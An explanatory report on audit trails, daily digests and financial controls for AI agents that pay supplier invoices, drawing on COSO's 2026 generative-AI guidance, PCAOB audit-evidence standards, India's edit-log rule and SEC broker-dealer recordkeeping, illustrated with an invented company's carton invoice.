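# Audit trails and daily activity digests for AI agents that act on company finances

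## What audit trails and daily digests are, and where they fit in a company's financial controls

An audit trail is a chronological record of actions from which a reviewer can reconstruct what happened, who did it, when, and on what authority. A daily activity digest summarizes one day's entries in that record for the person who has to check them. Companies are handing bookkeeping and payment work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software, in this case accounting and payment systems. Such an agent can read a supplier's invoice, pick the account it belongs to, pay it and enter the payment in the books before any employee has looked at the invoice. When a clerk prepares a payment and a manager signs it, the manager can check it before the money leaves the bank. With an agent, the check often comes after the payment, and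 the reviewer depends on whatever the software recorded at the time.

From here on, this report uses an invented company as its example, with round figures to keep the sums easy. The company's agent makes 400 supplier payments a day, averaging $2,000 each, for a daily total of about $800,000. Its payments are capped at $1 million a day. Nobody approves them one by one. The controller, who runs the company's accounts, reads a digest of each day's payments at 09:00 the next morning.

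### One invoice, from arrival to bank statement

Suppose a packaging supplier emails the company an invoice for 500 cartons at $4 each, $2,000 in total. The agent opens the attachment and copies out the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank details. To go further, it has to send requests to other systems. Each request, together with its inputs and the reply, is a tool call. The first tool call looks up the purchase order.

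The audit trail has to start at this point, not at the payment. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" from beginning to result. A bank's list of outgoing payments would not meet that requirement, because it would show that $2,000 went to a packaging supplier on Tuesday but not the order, the delivery or the rule that allowed the payment.

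Next the agent compares the invoice with the purchase order (what the company asked for) and the delivery receipt (what the warehouse counted in). If the warehouse counted only 450 cartons, the invoice is $200 too high and becomes an exception, an action that a rule marks for human attention. Ciaran Cosgrave, whose consultancy Nearform builds agents for financial firms, described this job in *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute. The agent matches thousands of invoices, isolates the ones that fail and drafts the query to the supplier, and the accountant deals only with the failures. This could save a great deal of time, but the accountant never sees an invoice that passed the match when it should have failed.

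The agent then codes the cost, which means assigning it to an account in the ledger. Cartons belong under packaging costs. If the agent codes them as equipment, the company spreads the cost over several years and overstates this year's profit, even though it paid the right supplier the right amount. Companies guard against this kind of error through internal control over financial reporting. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that US auditors of listed companies follow, defines this as a process to provide reasonable assurance that financial statements are reliable. The process covers keeping accurate records, spending only with management's authorisation, and preventing or detecting in a timely way any unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the statements.

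The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), an introduction from a US auditors' body, explains that a control system can give reasonable but not absolute assurance, because people make mistakes, controls cost money, and fraud or collusion can defeat a good design. One miscoded carton invoice would rarely matter to the published accounts, but a coding rule that the agent misapplies all year might, because the agent handles about $200 million a year ($800,000 a day over 250 working days).

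An AI agent changes the approval step more than any other. An approval is a preventive control, a check that can stop an action before it takes effect. Companies usually combine it with segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or system may request, approve, execute and record the same transaction. In an example from the Center for Audit Quality, an employee who may initiate a payment to a supplier may not also sign the cheque. Its guide explains that two people are less likely to collude than one is to cheat alone, and that two people are less likely to make the same mistake.

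The US Government Accountability Office, which sets the control rules for federal agencies, divides the duties into authority, custody and accounting in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*. For the carton invoice, authority is the decision to pay, custody is access to the bank account, and accounting is the ledger entry. The example company's agent holds all three. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break*, from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, treats this concentration of duties as a bigger danger than invented facts, because an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments undoes the separation that companies spent decades building. The remaining checks before payment are the match with the order and the delivery, and the $1 million cap. The cap works as a separate control only if a system other than the agent enforces it.

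At 10:00 on Tuesday the agent sends a "create payment" request and the bank returns a confirmation. The ledger already shows the packaging cost and the $2,000 the company owes. The agent posts an entry that clears the debt and reduces cash by the same amount.

Reconciliation comes last. The company compares two independent records of the same money, here the cash account in its ledger and the bank statement, and explains the differences. This is a detective control, which finds an error after the action has taken effect. It can find a payment that the books show but the bank never received, or a withdrawal that the books lack. But it misses errors that appear in both records, which matters a good deal with agents. If the agent pays the wrong supplier $2,000 and then records a $2,000 payment to that supplier, the ledger and the bank statement agree, and reconciliation finds no difference.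 To catch the error, someone would have to check the purchase order or hear from the supplier who is still waiting for the money.

The digest is also a detective control, because the controller reads about the 10:00 payment 23 hours after it went out. The Center for Audit Quality classes reviews of this general kind, in which a manager compares recorded amounts with expected ones, as "management review controls", and notes that their precision depends partly on how aggregated the information is. A daily total of $800,000 looks just as ordinary when one payment went to the wrong recipient, so a useful digest needs to show more than totals.

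Under GAO's standards, managers should first consider preventive controls, such as having a person approve every payment, because these are generally the cheaper way to limit fraud and improper payments. In the rare cases where managers cannot put a preventive control in place, they should strengthen and speed up detective controls. GAO adds that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how promptly managers correct the problems it finds. The standards bind federal agencies, not private companies, but the reasoning applies to both. At one minute each, the example company's 400 approvals would take six hours and forty minutes, most of a working day, and the person doing them would probably not still be reading carefully by the end. That is a good reason not to require a person's approval for routine carton invoices, but it doesn't justify skipping approval for a $90,000 payment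 to a supplier the company has never used.

### How much authority the agent holds

A company can choose a level of control between approving everything an agent does and approving nothing. In CFO Upside's 2026 article *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, chief financial officer of Aptitude Software, separated four uses of AI: analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing a journal (an entry for the ledger) for a person to approve, and acting autonomously. In the carton case, an agent that only analyses would report that packaging costs rose this month. An agent that recommends would propose paying this invoice on Friday. An agent that prepares journals would fill in the ledger entry and wait for approval. The example company's agent acts autonomously, so it pays the invoice, posts the entry, and tells the controller the next morning.

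Paqvalén would not go that far yet. He wants a human to approve AI-prepared journals before he considers anything more autonomous. He also wants to be able to trace each output to the underlying transaction and the accounting rule behind it, and to reverse mistakes. In his view, the controls belong in the accounting process itself and should not be "left to a prompt", the written instructions the model receives. His caution carries a little more weight because his company sells accounting technology, and he was arguing against the fastest use of the kind of product his industry offers.

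Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, told CFO Upside that an agent might prepare or initiate a payment request, but that this should not automatically give it authority to approve and execute the transaction. Spending limits and lists of approved recipients would still apply, and high-value or unusual payments would need a human approval or several independent authorisations. She added that a second agent checking the first does not necessarily provide independent oversight if both share the same permissions or weaknesses. This follows from the argument for segregation of duties, which relies on two people seldom making the same mistake. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake when they read the same misleading invoice.

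Companies have good reason to be stricter about payments than about journals. An accountant can reverse a wrong journal the same morning, but recovering a wrong payment takes the recipient's cooperation or a bank's help. Sources differ on whether agents should handle approvals. PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO’s Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents* advises mid-sized companies to automate payment investigations, reconciliation and approvals before they let agents move money independently. Berkon would not let an agent approve transactions by default, at least not those it has prepared.

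Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, would apply segregation of duties to the people around the agent by separating the employees who configure the AI tools from those who approve the accounting results. In the example company, the controller therefore could not both write the agent's payment rules and review the digest each morning, because they would be checking their own work. Quiambao also said the reviewer must understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it, and he wanted documents showing that the review took place. If the controller only skims the digest and closes it, an auditor has no record of the review to examine.

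Small headcount creates pressure in the other direction. Garner Health, a company approaching 750 employees, has four people in accounting and three in financial planning. Its finance chief, Jake Shuster, told CFO Upside that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generates everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close, and that staff must know "what good looks like". Bank reconciliation is a detective control, so the AI is doing some of the checking as well as some of the work. Whether that is safe depends almost entirely on how closely the four accountants review its output.

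### How common this is, and how ready companies are

The largest recent survey on the subject is *Agents of Change* from Avalara, which sells tax-compliance software, including AI agents. The polling company Censuswide questioned 1,505 finance chiefs and senior finance leaders between 15 and 22 June 2026. *How the race to deploy AI agents is outrunning finance governance* (Arora, 2026), a post on Avalara's own blog, presents the company's products as part of the answer to the survey's worrying findings. According to the method note in Insightful Accountant's *Avalara Survey*, a reprint of the press release, all respondents worked at companies with at least $10 million in revenue that had deployed, piloted or actively evaluated agents in the past year. The survey therefore cannot show what share of all companies use agents.

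In accounts payable, the department that would handle the carton invoice, 11% of users let agents act on their own. The figure was 14% for financial reporting and the monthly close, and 19% for financial planning, the highest of the seven processes. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* explains that people review only the exceptions when agents act on their own, and that in every process the most common arrangement was for AI to recommend and a person to approve. The example company is therefore in a minority, even among companies already interested in agents.

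Avalara's findings on readiness are more pessimistic, partly because of how it combined the answers. It reports that 30% had not updated their internal controls in the past year to account for agents, but the footnotes in Insightful Accountant show that 26 of those 30 percentage points came from companies that had updated them within roughly the past two years. The 76% who "lack dedicated in-house expertise" include 20% who rely on their own IT department and 20% who are hiring or training for the role. Only 16% had nobody responsible.

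Only 28% of respondents require a vendor's agent to have documented audit logs showing how it reaches its decisions before it may operate, and a third don't formally require any safeguards. Yet 53% said they were very confident that they could explain an agent's actions to an auditor or regulator, while 76% had no dedicated expert in the finance department who understands how the agents work. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 29% of respondents (53 plus 76, less 100) were very confident despite having no such expert. Some of them may have colleagues in IT who can help, but others are probably overconfident.

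Surveys from organisations that do not sell accounting software suggest a slower spread. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 183 finance leaders in May and June 2025 and found that 59% used some kind of AI in finance, compared with 58% in 2024 and 37% in 2023. The share using agents can be no higher, since these figures cover all types of AI. After surveying 314 organisations in September and October 2025, Gartner (2026) described agents in finance as at an early stage of adoption, with strong intentions to invest. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) used a March survey of 204 finance leaders to report that finance departments were moving AI rapidly from experiment into production, though 63% said implementation in 2025 had been slower than expected.

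PYMNTS Intelligence (2025) surveyed 60 finance chiefs by telephone in July 2025, all at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Nearly 7% (about four people) had deployed agents, and another 5% (three people) were running pilots. *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reports that none was ready to give an agent both unrestricted access to company data and permission to execute transactions. The survey is small and more than a year old, but it fits Avalara's finding that most companies have a person check payments before they are made. Deloitte found that 21% of companies claimed a mature model for governing autonomous agents, according to Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs*. Deloitte sells advice on governing agents, and its figure covers companies' use of agents generally, not just in finance.

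A company that lets an agent pay first and checks later still faces two questions. The first is what record is enough for a controller or an outside auditor to accept that a payment was proper. A line reading "payment created, $2,000" is not enough. In 2026 COSO, the body behind the best-known US framework for internal control, published guidance on the evidence that an AI system's work requires. The second question is what a review can achieve after the money has left, for example when a payment goes out at 10:00 on Tuesday and the controller starts reading at 09:00 on Wednesday.

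## The 2026 COSO guidance: what accountants accept as evidence of an AI agent's work

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body that five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives have run since 1985. It can't make law, but it has influence through its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of 2013, which divides a control system into five components (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring) and 17 principles. The managers of a US-listed company must assess its internal control over financial reporting every year against a recognised framework, and most choose COSO's. An outside auditor who tests those controls uses the same framework.

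On 23 February 2026 COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), its guidance on applying the framework to generative AI, in which COSO includes AI agents. Three of the five authors are accounting academics, one works for Ernst & Young and one for Meta. COSO describes the guidance as general information, so companies don't have to follow it. It will probably still carry weight in practice, because auditors who already judge companies against COSO's 17 principles have good reason to consult COSO's own account of how those principles apply to agents.

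Accountants can test an ordinary matching program once and rely on it until someone changes the code, because it gives the same answer to the same invoice every time. A language model may answer differently each time, and its supplier can change it with little notice. Emett and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". When the example company's agent reports that the carton invoice matches the purchase order, the company still needs evidence that it does.

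### Relying on the agent or redoing its work

How much evidence the company needs depends on what COSO calls reliance. Management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a financial control is well designed or works. In Emett and colleagues' example of reliance, AI matches each journal entry to its supporting documents, and management approves the posting based only on the AI's result. In their example of non-reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes all or some of them and documents the review. COSO accepts less evidence in the second case.

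The example company relies on the agent's work, because its main check on a supplier payment is the agent's match, the controller reads a digest instead of the invoices, and nobody redoes the work. COSO would expect the company to meet the same standard of evidence as for any other financial control. The company would need to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose the items it sampled, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

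The model version matters because test results for one version are weak evidence about its replacement. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to find clauses in scanned contracts. Accuracy fell after a supplier updated the software that turns scanned pages into text. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours, which is only possible if someone knows which version was running before. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) warns of "invisible AI" inside the large software packages that companies use for accounting, where a company may not record the model version because it doesn't know the model is there.

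Suppose four of the agent's 400 matches on Tuesday are wrong, and the controller redoes 20 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the four is about 19%. If the agent makes errors at the same rate every day, the chance rises to about 64% over a five-day week and 98% over 20 working days. Small random samples can therefore reveal a persistent problem with the agent, though they will probably miss any particular bad payment. Checking the 20 largest payments would cover more money but might never include a carton invoice. COSO lets the company decide how to choose the sample and asks it to explain its reasons.

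If the warehouse counted 450 cartons instead of 500, the evidence for that exception should show who decided to pay $1,800 instead of $2,000, and why. An exception queue that is empty by Friday shows that somebody cleared it, but not who made each decision or why.

COSO's non-reliance example permits a sample but sets no minimum size, which blurs the line between reliance and non-reliance. A controller who redoes 20 of 400 matches still depends on the agent for the other 380, which sounds a lot like reliance under COSO's definition. A company could use a token sample to claim the lighter standard. It is safer to keep the fuller evidence in both cases, since recording a version number takes almost no effort.

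### Letting the agent post entries by itself

COSO's most concrete advice is about an agent that reconciles accounts and posts the resulting entries without approval. In the example from Emett and colleagues, the agent posts an entry only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exception. It puts everything else in a queue, with enough context for a person to decide.

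To validate a threshold, the company could run the agent on 2,000 old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows. FEI (2026), a framework for AI in financial reporting written by controllers and accounting chiefs at large companies, calls this performance testing. FEI is the finance executives' association among COSO's five sponsors. Suppose the agent would post 1,800 of the invoices and get 9 wrong at a threshold of 95% confidence, but post 1,900 and get 19 wrong at 90%. At 400 payments a day, the lower threshold would remove 20 invoices from the queue each day and let through about two more errors, worth roughly $4,000 in total.

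Whoever has to clear the queue will be tempted by the lower threshold, especially at the end of the month. COSO lists this "threshold creep" among the risks of automated posting. It advises companies to lock the configuration, require several people to approve any change to the threshold, log the evidence for the change and sample the agent's postings afterwards. It also recommends that different people configure the system and review its results, as Quiambao suggested.

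Even a well-tested threshold can miss a forged invoice, because the confidence score measures how well the documents match, and a forgery that copies a genuine order can match perfectly. A company could use the policy exceptions to guard against this by sending every invoice with new bank details to the queue, however confident the agent is.

Exception rules can also create too much work, even if no wrong entry reaches the books. In another COSO example, a shared accounting centre used AI to match sales and purchases between companies in the same group. Someone had misconfigured a currency conversion, so the system flagged multiple matches as exceptions at month-end and delayed the close by two days. The centre then added an automatic check of exchange rates each morning and a dashboard for the controller.

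COSO also tells companies to redo some reconciliations by hand periodically, attach the reason for any human override to the transaction, and "keep full audit trails for unattended postings". It doesn't define "full" there, though elsewhere it mentions prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, versions and confidence scores.

These controls suit journal entries better than payments. COSO suggests tracking how often people reverse the agent's postings, but for supplier payments that rate would depend partly on whether the wrong recipients were willing to return the money.

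### COSO's advice on agents is thin

COSO sorts AI uses into eight types, and the fourth, "workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution", covers agents. Emett and colleagues give the example of an agent that pulls account balances, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks, escalates exceptions and compiles the results for a person to review. Finance departments are now buying similar agents.

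The detailed profile at the back of the guidance is narrower and deals mostly with routing, meaning which task goes to which person. In its worked example, an internal audit system sent a control test to a junior employee because someone had tagged the staff's expertise incorrectly. The manager of the process added a second check for high-risk papers.

Routing can undermine segregation of duties. Suppose the example company sends each disputed invoice to the employee who knows the supplier best. That employee may also have added the supplier to the system, and can now approve its invoices too. Each rule looked sensible by itself, but together they gave one person two duties the company meant to separate. COSO advises companies to simulate routing changes before they go live, have several people approve them, show users why a task came to them, and audit where tasks actually went.

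But the profile doesn't cover spending limits, the agent's own login credentials or a record of its tool calls, which is a real gap in guidance published in 2026. The fraud section includes a warning that agents bring "authorization risks, excessive agency, and insecure interfaces", but no details. A company whose agent makes payments has to combine this profile with the one for automated posting, and probably the one for reading documents, and then work out the payment controls itself.

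### The entry that nobody made

In a case that COSO calls "The Vanishing Accrual", the record of the AI's actions would have been little help. An accrual records a cost that a company has incurred but not yet been billed for. Emett and colleagues describe an accounting team whose AI recorded accruals automatically from the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI missed the change and failed to make the monthly accrual.

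Suppose the supplier is a haulage firm that used to bill $30,000 a month and now bills $90,000 a quarter. At the end of January the company has used $30,000 of haulage and recorded none of it, so it overstates its profit by $30,000. The agent's log may be accurate, but a reviewer wouldn't find the error there. The log records only the actions the agent took, and the agent took none here. Reconciling the bank account wouldn't reveal the error either, because no money had moved.

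COSO's team found the omission through variance analysis, which compares recorded amounts with expected ones. A recorded haulage cost of zero is easy to notice when the expected cost is $30,000. The method works because the expected amounts come from a source other than the log. If the agent also prepared the forecast from the same invoices, it might predict no haulage cost for January, and the analysis would show no variance.

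Variance analysis is also slow and can miss small errors. The team found the problem at month-end, the search for it lengthened the close, and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month. A missing $500 would probably have been too small to prompt an investigation. The team added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at every close, and variance limits that trigger an immediate investigation. A simpler addition would be to check the agent's log against a list of the entries the company expects each month. COSO names no company in the case, so the case shows how such an error can happen but not how often it does.

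### What an outside auditor has to test

An outside auditor often sees the record of an agent's work months later and has to decide whether to believe it. The PCAOB amended AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence, in 2024. It says the changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the 2026 audit is the first under the new text.

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) reproduces the new paragraph .10A, which covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to its auditor, such as purchase orders, shipping documents and cash receipts. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must then test either the information for modifications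 or the company's controls over handling it.

The carton invoice arrives as an email attachment, and the agent copies its contents into a row of data. An auditor who receives only the row can't tell whether the agent misread 450 cartons as 500, so the company should keep the attachment as well as the row.

Audit firms found the paragraph unclear. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality asked for more time in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*. The PCAOB kept the date, but said in a September statement that it won't treat the lack of separate testing as a violation if the auditor weighs the risks and concludes there is no more than a "remote possibility" that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. Its staff published examples in October. That conclusion seems easier to defend for a file nobody has touched than for data an agent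 has extracted and rearranged.

The company produces the agent's log, so paragraph .10A doesn't cover it. Under AS 1105, auditors test such information for accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over its accuracy and completeness. An auditor would want to know whether the agent can make a payment without creating a log entry, and who can edit the log afterwards. Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, explains that when auditors test a company's controls over electronic information, they must include the relevant general IT controls, such as those over access and software changes.

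The PCAOB also amended AS 2301, the standard on how auditors respond to risk. Auditors who use software to test transactions in detail must investigate whether the items it flags indicate misstatements or weak controls. If the software flagged 1% of the example company's roughly 100,000 annual payments, the auditor would have about 1,000 items to investigate.

Gadzhieva reports that PCAOB inspectors have criticised audit firms for using AI to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated it, what data it used or how they assessed false alarms. The inspectors counted this as a deficiency whether or not the AI's answer was right. These findings concern auditors' tools, not companies' agents, but a company should expect an auditor held to that standard to ask similar questions about the company's agent.

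Fewer companies may face a full outside test of their controls. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has proposed raising to $2 billion the value of publicly held shares at which a listed company needs an auditor's report on its internal control. The Center for Audit Quality's council of audit committee members called the proposal too broad.

### What the regulators have said about agents

As of early December 2026, neither the PCAOB nor the SEC appears to have issued rules specific to agents in company accounting. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments concern technology-assisted analysis in general, and its project on data and technology, which includes AI, is still at the research stage, according to Fieldguide, which sells audit software. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that when the board asked in spring 2026 what its priorities should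 be, dozens of respondents put AI near the top. The board also plans a formal process for auditors to ask about novel problems, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*.

SEC officials have preferred general principles. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Anita Doutt, then acting deputy chief accountant, named the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as a key safeguard. On 3 December 2026 the SEC published a statement by its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order.) According to *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, the statement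 says that existing laws and control frameworks still apply, and that management can't pass responsibility for the financial statements to a technology supplier. The example company's managers would therefore still be responsible to the SEC if its agent miscoded a year of invoices.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, addresses agents directly in its November 2026 framework, which Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) summarises. The framework matches controls to an agent's autonomy and the harm it could do. An agent that acts with significant autonomy and can affect money falls in the most critical of four tiers. Examiners will consider, among other things, the limits on what an agent may do and whether staff can shut it off. The framework covers only banks and creates no enforceable standards, but by its criteria the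 example company's agent would clearly belong in the top tier.

### Whether the record costs more than it saves

Emett and colleagues write that documentation should be proportionate to a system's significance and regulatory exposure, and that "the goal is traceability, not paperwork". It should show what the company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, without undermining efficiency. Keeping documentation proportionate addresses a finance chief's fair objection that all this evidence recreates the work the agent was supposed to remove.

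The answer is right that storage costs almost nothing. If each payment takes ten tool calls and each call produces five kilobytes of log, the company stores 20 megabytes a day, or about five gigabytes a year.

Staff time is the larger expense. Approving all 400 payments at a minute each would take six hours and 40 minutes a day. With the 95% threshold, 40 invoices a day go to the queue, and the controller's staff might redo another 20 matches as a sample. Those 60 items take three hours at three minutes each, but five hours at five minutes each, which reduces the saving to an hour and 40 minutes. So the objection is partly valid, particularly for an agent that produces many exceptions. A company with such an agent would do better to fix it than to stop keeping the evidence.

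Auditors could also push the cost up. Gadzhieva's article for CalCPA describes a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors might "turn over every rock" in the documentation of auditors' AI models, making AI-assisted procedures costlier to defend than manual sampling. FEI's framework is meant to avoid a similar problem inside companies by checking an AI system's results instead of its inner workings. This seems sensible for invoice matching, because an auditor can establish that the company ordered 500 cartons and received 450 without knowing why the model read the delivery note as it did.

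COSO gives no figures for what is proportionate, so each company has to decide for itself, before it knows which payment someone will question. It can't go back later and log a tool call it didn't record, which is a reason to record nearly everything automatically and limit how much of it people read. For some financial records, the law already sets what a company must keep and for how long.

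## Laws that already require an audit trail in financial records

Legislators wrote most of the laws on financial records with clerks and ordinary accounting software in mind. India requires every company that uses accounting software to keep an edit log. US law requires listed companies to keep accurate books but doesn't specify how to log changes, except at firms that trade securities. The EU has logging rules for AI systems, but they mostly don't apply to bookkeeping.

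One small correction is enough to compare these laws. On Tuesday, the example company's agent codes the $2,000 carton invoice as equipment. At 08:15 on Wednesday, before the controller opens the digest, the agent moves the cost to packaging. The ledger is now correct, but an auditor may still want to know that there was an earlier entry, who or what replaced it, and when.

### India: an edit log that nobody can switch off

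Rule 3 of India's *Companies (Accounts) Rules, 2014* has the most direct requirement. A company that keeps its books in accounting software may use only software that records an audit trail of every transaction, keeps a dated edit log of each change, and prevents anyone from disabling the audit trail. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 April 2023. The government had planned to start two years earlier but postponed the rule twice, each time within a day of the planned start.

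If the example company were Indian, its edit log would have to show the carton entry changing from equipment to packaging on Wednesday. The rule requires the date of the change but not the hour, and it doesn't mention who made the change. Most accounting programs probably record a username too. The company would also have to keep records complete and unaltered, either in the format it received them in or in one that presents them accurately, which is another reason to keep the supplier's emailed invoice. KPMG's *Trends in audit trail reporting* (2025) gives the minimum retention period for the audit trail as eight years. At the five gigabytes a year estimated earlier, a full log of the agent's tool calls would total only 40 gigabytes over that time.

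India also makes auditors report on the log. Rule 11(g) of the separate rules on audits requires them to state whether the software had an audit trail, whether it ran all year for all transactions, whether anyone tampered with it, and whether the company preserved it (text reproduced on a branch website of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India). These reports are public, so readers can see how well a legal duty to keep an audit trail works in practice.

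So far it works rather badly. KPMG read the auditors' reports on 93 of India's 100 largest listed companies for the year to March 2025, and found that 55 of them (59%) noted some exception. In 32 companies the software did not log changes by privileged users, and in 31 it did not log changes at the level of the database. (Many companies had both problems.)

These two gaps can leave changes to the ledger unrecorded. A privileged user, such as a database administrator, can often change a figure directly in the ledger's database table without going through the accounting screens. If only the screens write to the log, the log won't include that change. An AI agent could easily end up with the same access, because giving it an administrator's login is quicker than working out which permissions it needs. The agent's correction at 08:15 might then be missing from the log, even though the company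 believes it has an audit trail.

In 12 companies, some of which may also have had one or both of the other problems, an outside service provider's report was missing or did not cover the audit trail. A company that rents its agent from a software supplier could have the same problem, so it would help to specify in the contract what the supplier logs and who can see those logs.

KPMG also compared results for 92 of the companies with the year before. The number with exceptions fell from 55 to 54, because three companies had fixed all their problems and two others had new ones. KPMG doesn't regard this as stagnation, because the audit trail is built deep into the software and a company may have to replace the product or wait for its supplier to upgrade it. That explanation is fair, but three companies in a year is still slow progress for businesses of this size.

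Auditors found no material weakness in financial controls at any of the 55 companies, and KPMG found no exception that was solely about tampering. These findings are only partly reassuring, because an auditor was much less likely to find tampering where the log was not running.

India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), found this problem when it inspected five audits by Walker Chandiok for the year to March 2024. Its *Inspection Report M/s Walker Chandiok & Co. LLP (WCCL)* (2026) criticised the auditors of one company for failing to show what other controls made up for a disabled audit trail, and found similar deficiencies in the other four audits. NFRA chose the five largely because they looked risky, so they don't represent the firm's work as a whole.

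At the first company, according to the full text reproduced in TaxGuru's *Audit Firm Walker Chandiok & Co. LLP Pulled Up by NFRA* (2026), the auditors' own IT expert had found no audit trail for records including supplier payments, supplier balances and changes to master data, the standing information about suppliers and accounts. The partner in charge nevertheless concluded that he had come across no tampering, apart from what followed from the gaps themselves. The firm told NFRA that its procedures supported its conclusions, but accepted that its documentation could have been clearer.

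Suppose the example company has the same gap in its master data. At 09:55 someone replaces the carton supplier's bank details with their own. The agent pays $2,000 at 10:00, and at 10:05 the person restores the real details. The ledger shows an ordinary payment to an approved supplier, and nobody has edited a ledger entry. An edit log of the supplier file would show both changes, ten minutes apart. The bank's record of the receiving account would also reveal the fraud, but only if somebody compared it with the supplier's real details.

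Penalties for breaking the rule can be small. In December 2025 the Registrar of Companies in Ahmedabad fined Topsun Energy 300,000 rupees (about $3,300) and its managing director 50,000 rupees, according to the order in TaxGuru's *Order for Adjudication of Penalty* (2025). The company's software had no edit log in the first year of the rule. Topsun had reported itself and already bought new software, and the registrar applied a penalty meant for defaults in the board's annual report. The company's fine was less than twice the example company's average payment, though one order is weak evidence of how the rule is enforced in general.

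### United States: accurate books, and a stricter rule for brokers

The main US provision is Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977 through the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. It applies to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. These companies must keep books that accurately and fairly reflect their transactions in "reasonable detail", but the provision doesn't list the fields a log must contain. They also need accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of several things, including that transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation. The Act defines "reasonable" here as what would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs.

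The statute clearly requires the cost of the carton invoice to end up in the right account. It doesn't explicitly require the company to keep Tuesday's wrong entry, identify who corrected it or preserve the record for a fixed number of years. A prudent official would surely want the history of a correction to a $90,000 payment, but a company could argue that the final entry is enough detail for a $2,000 carton invoice corrected within a day.

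The statute allows "general or specific" authorisation. A manager who signs off one payment gives specific authorisation. A written rule that the agent may pay any invoice that matches its order and delivery, up to $1 million a day in total, looks like general authorisation. If it is, the statute doesn't require a person to approve each of the 400 payments. But the company has to be able to show what the rule was at 10:00 on Tuesday and that the agent kept to it. This may be hard to prove if someone has since overwritten the agent's instructions, even with a perfect record of the payment.

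The statute also requires companies to compare recorded assets with the assets they actually have "at reasonable intervals" and to act on any differences. The example company's bank reconciliation does this for cash.

The SEC sets much more exact requirements for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its Rule 17a-4 is a useful model for ordinary companies, though it doesn't bind them. Before 2022, a broker-dealer that kept electronic records had to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide, the commission adopted an alternative on 12 October 2022, with compliance due by 3 May 2023. A firm may now use a system that allows changes if the system keeps a complete audit trail of them. The SEC expected this to let many firms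 meet the rule with the systems they already use for business.

The current text is in the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the US government's online copy of the regulation. The audit trail must include every modification and deletion, with its date and time, and anything else needed to re-create the original record. If the example company were a broker-dealer, its audit trail would have to let an examiner see that the agent moved the $2,000 to packaging at 08:15 on Wednesday, and recover the entry as it stood on Tuesday. If the company used unerasable storage instead, it would keep Tuesday's entry unchanged and add the correction as a new record.

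The rule also requires the identity of the individual who made the change, but only "if applicable". Because an agent is not an individual, a firm could read this as requiring no name when an agent makes the correction, or as requiring the name of the employee who runs the agent. The SEC's guide repeats the phrase but does not explain how it applies to automated changes. It is safer to record both the agent's own login and the name of the employee responsible for the agent. Sharing a login between the agent and an employee is worse than recording no name, because the log would attribute the agent's corrections to an employee who may never have seen them.

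Broker-dealers must keep their ledgers for six years, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. The firm would have to keep the carton invoice for only three years, whether it treats the invoice as a bill payable or as business correspondence. In the fifth year, an examiner could therefore find a full history of the correction but no invoice to check it against.

### European Union: logging rules for other kinds of AI

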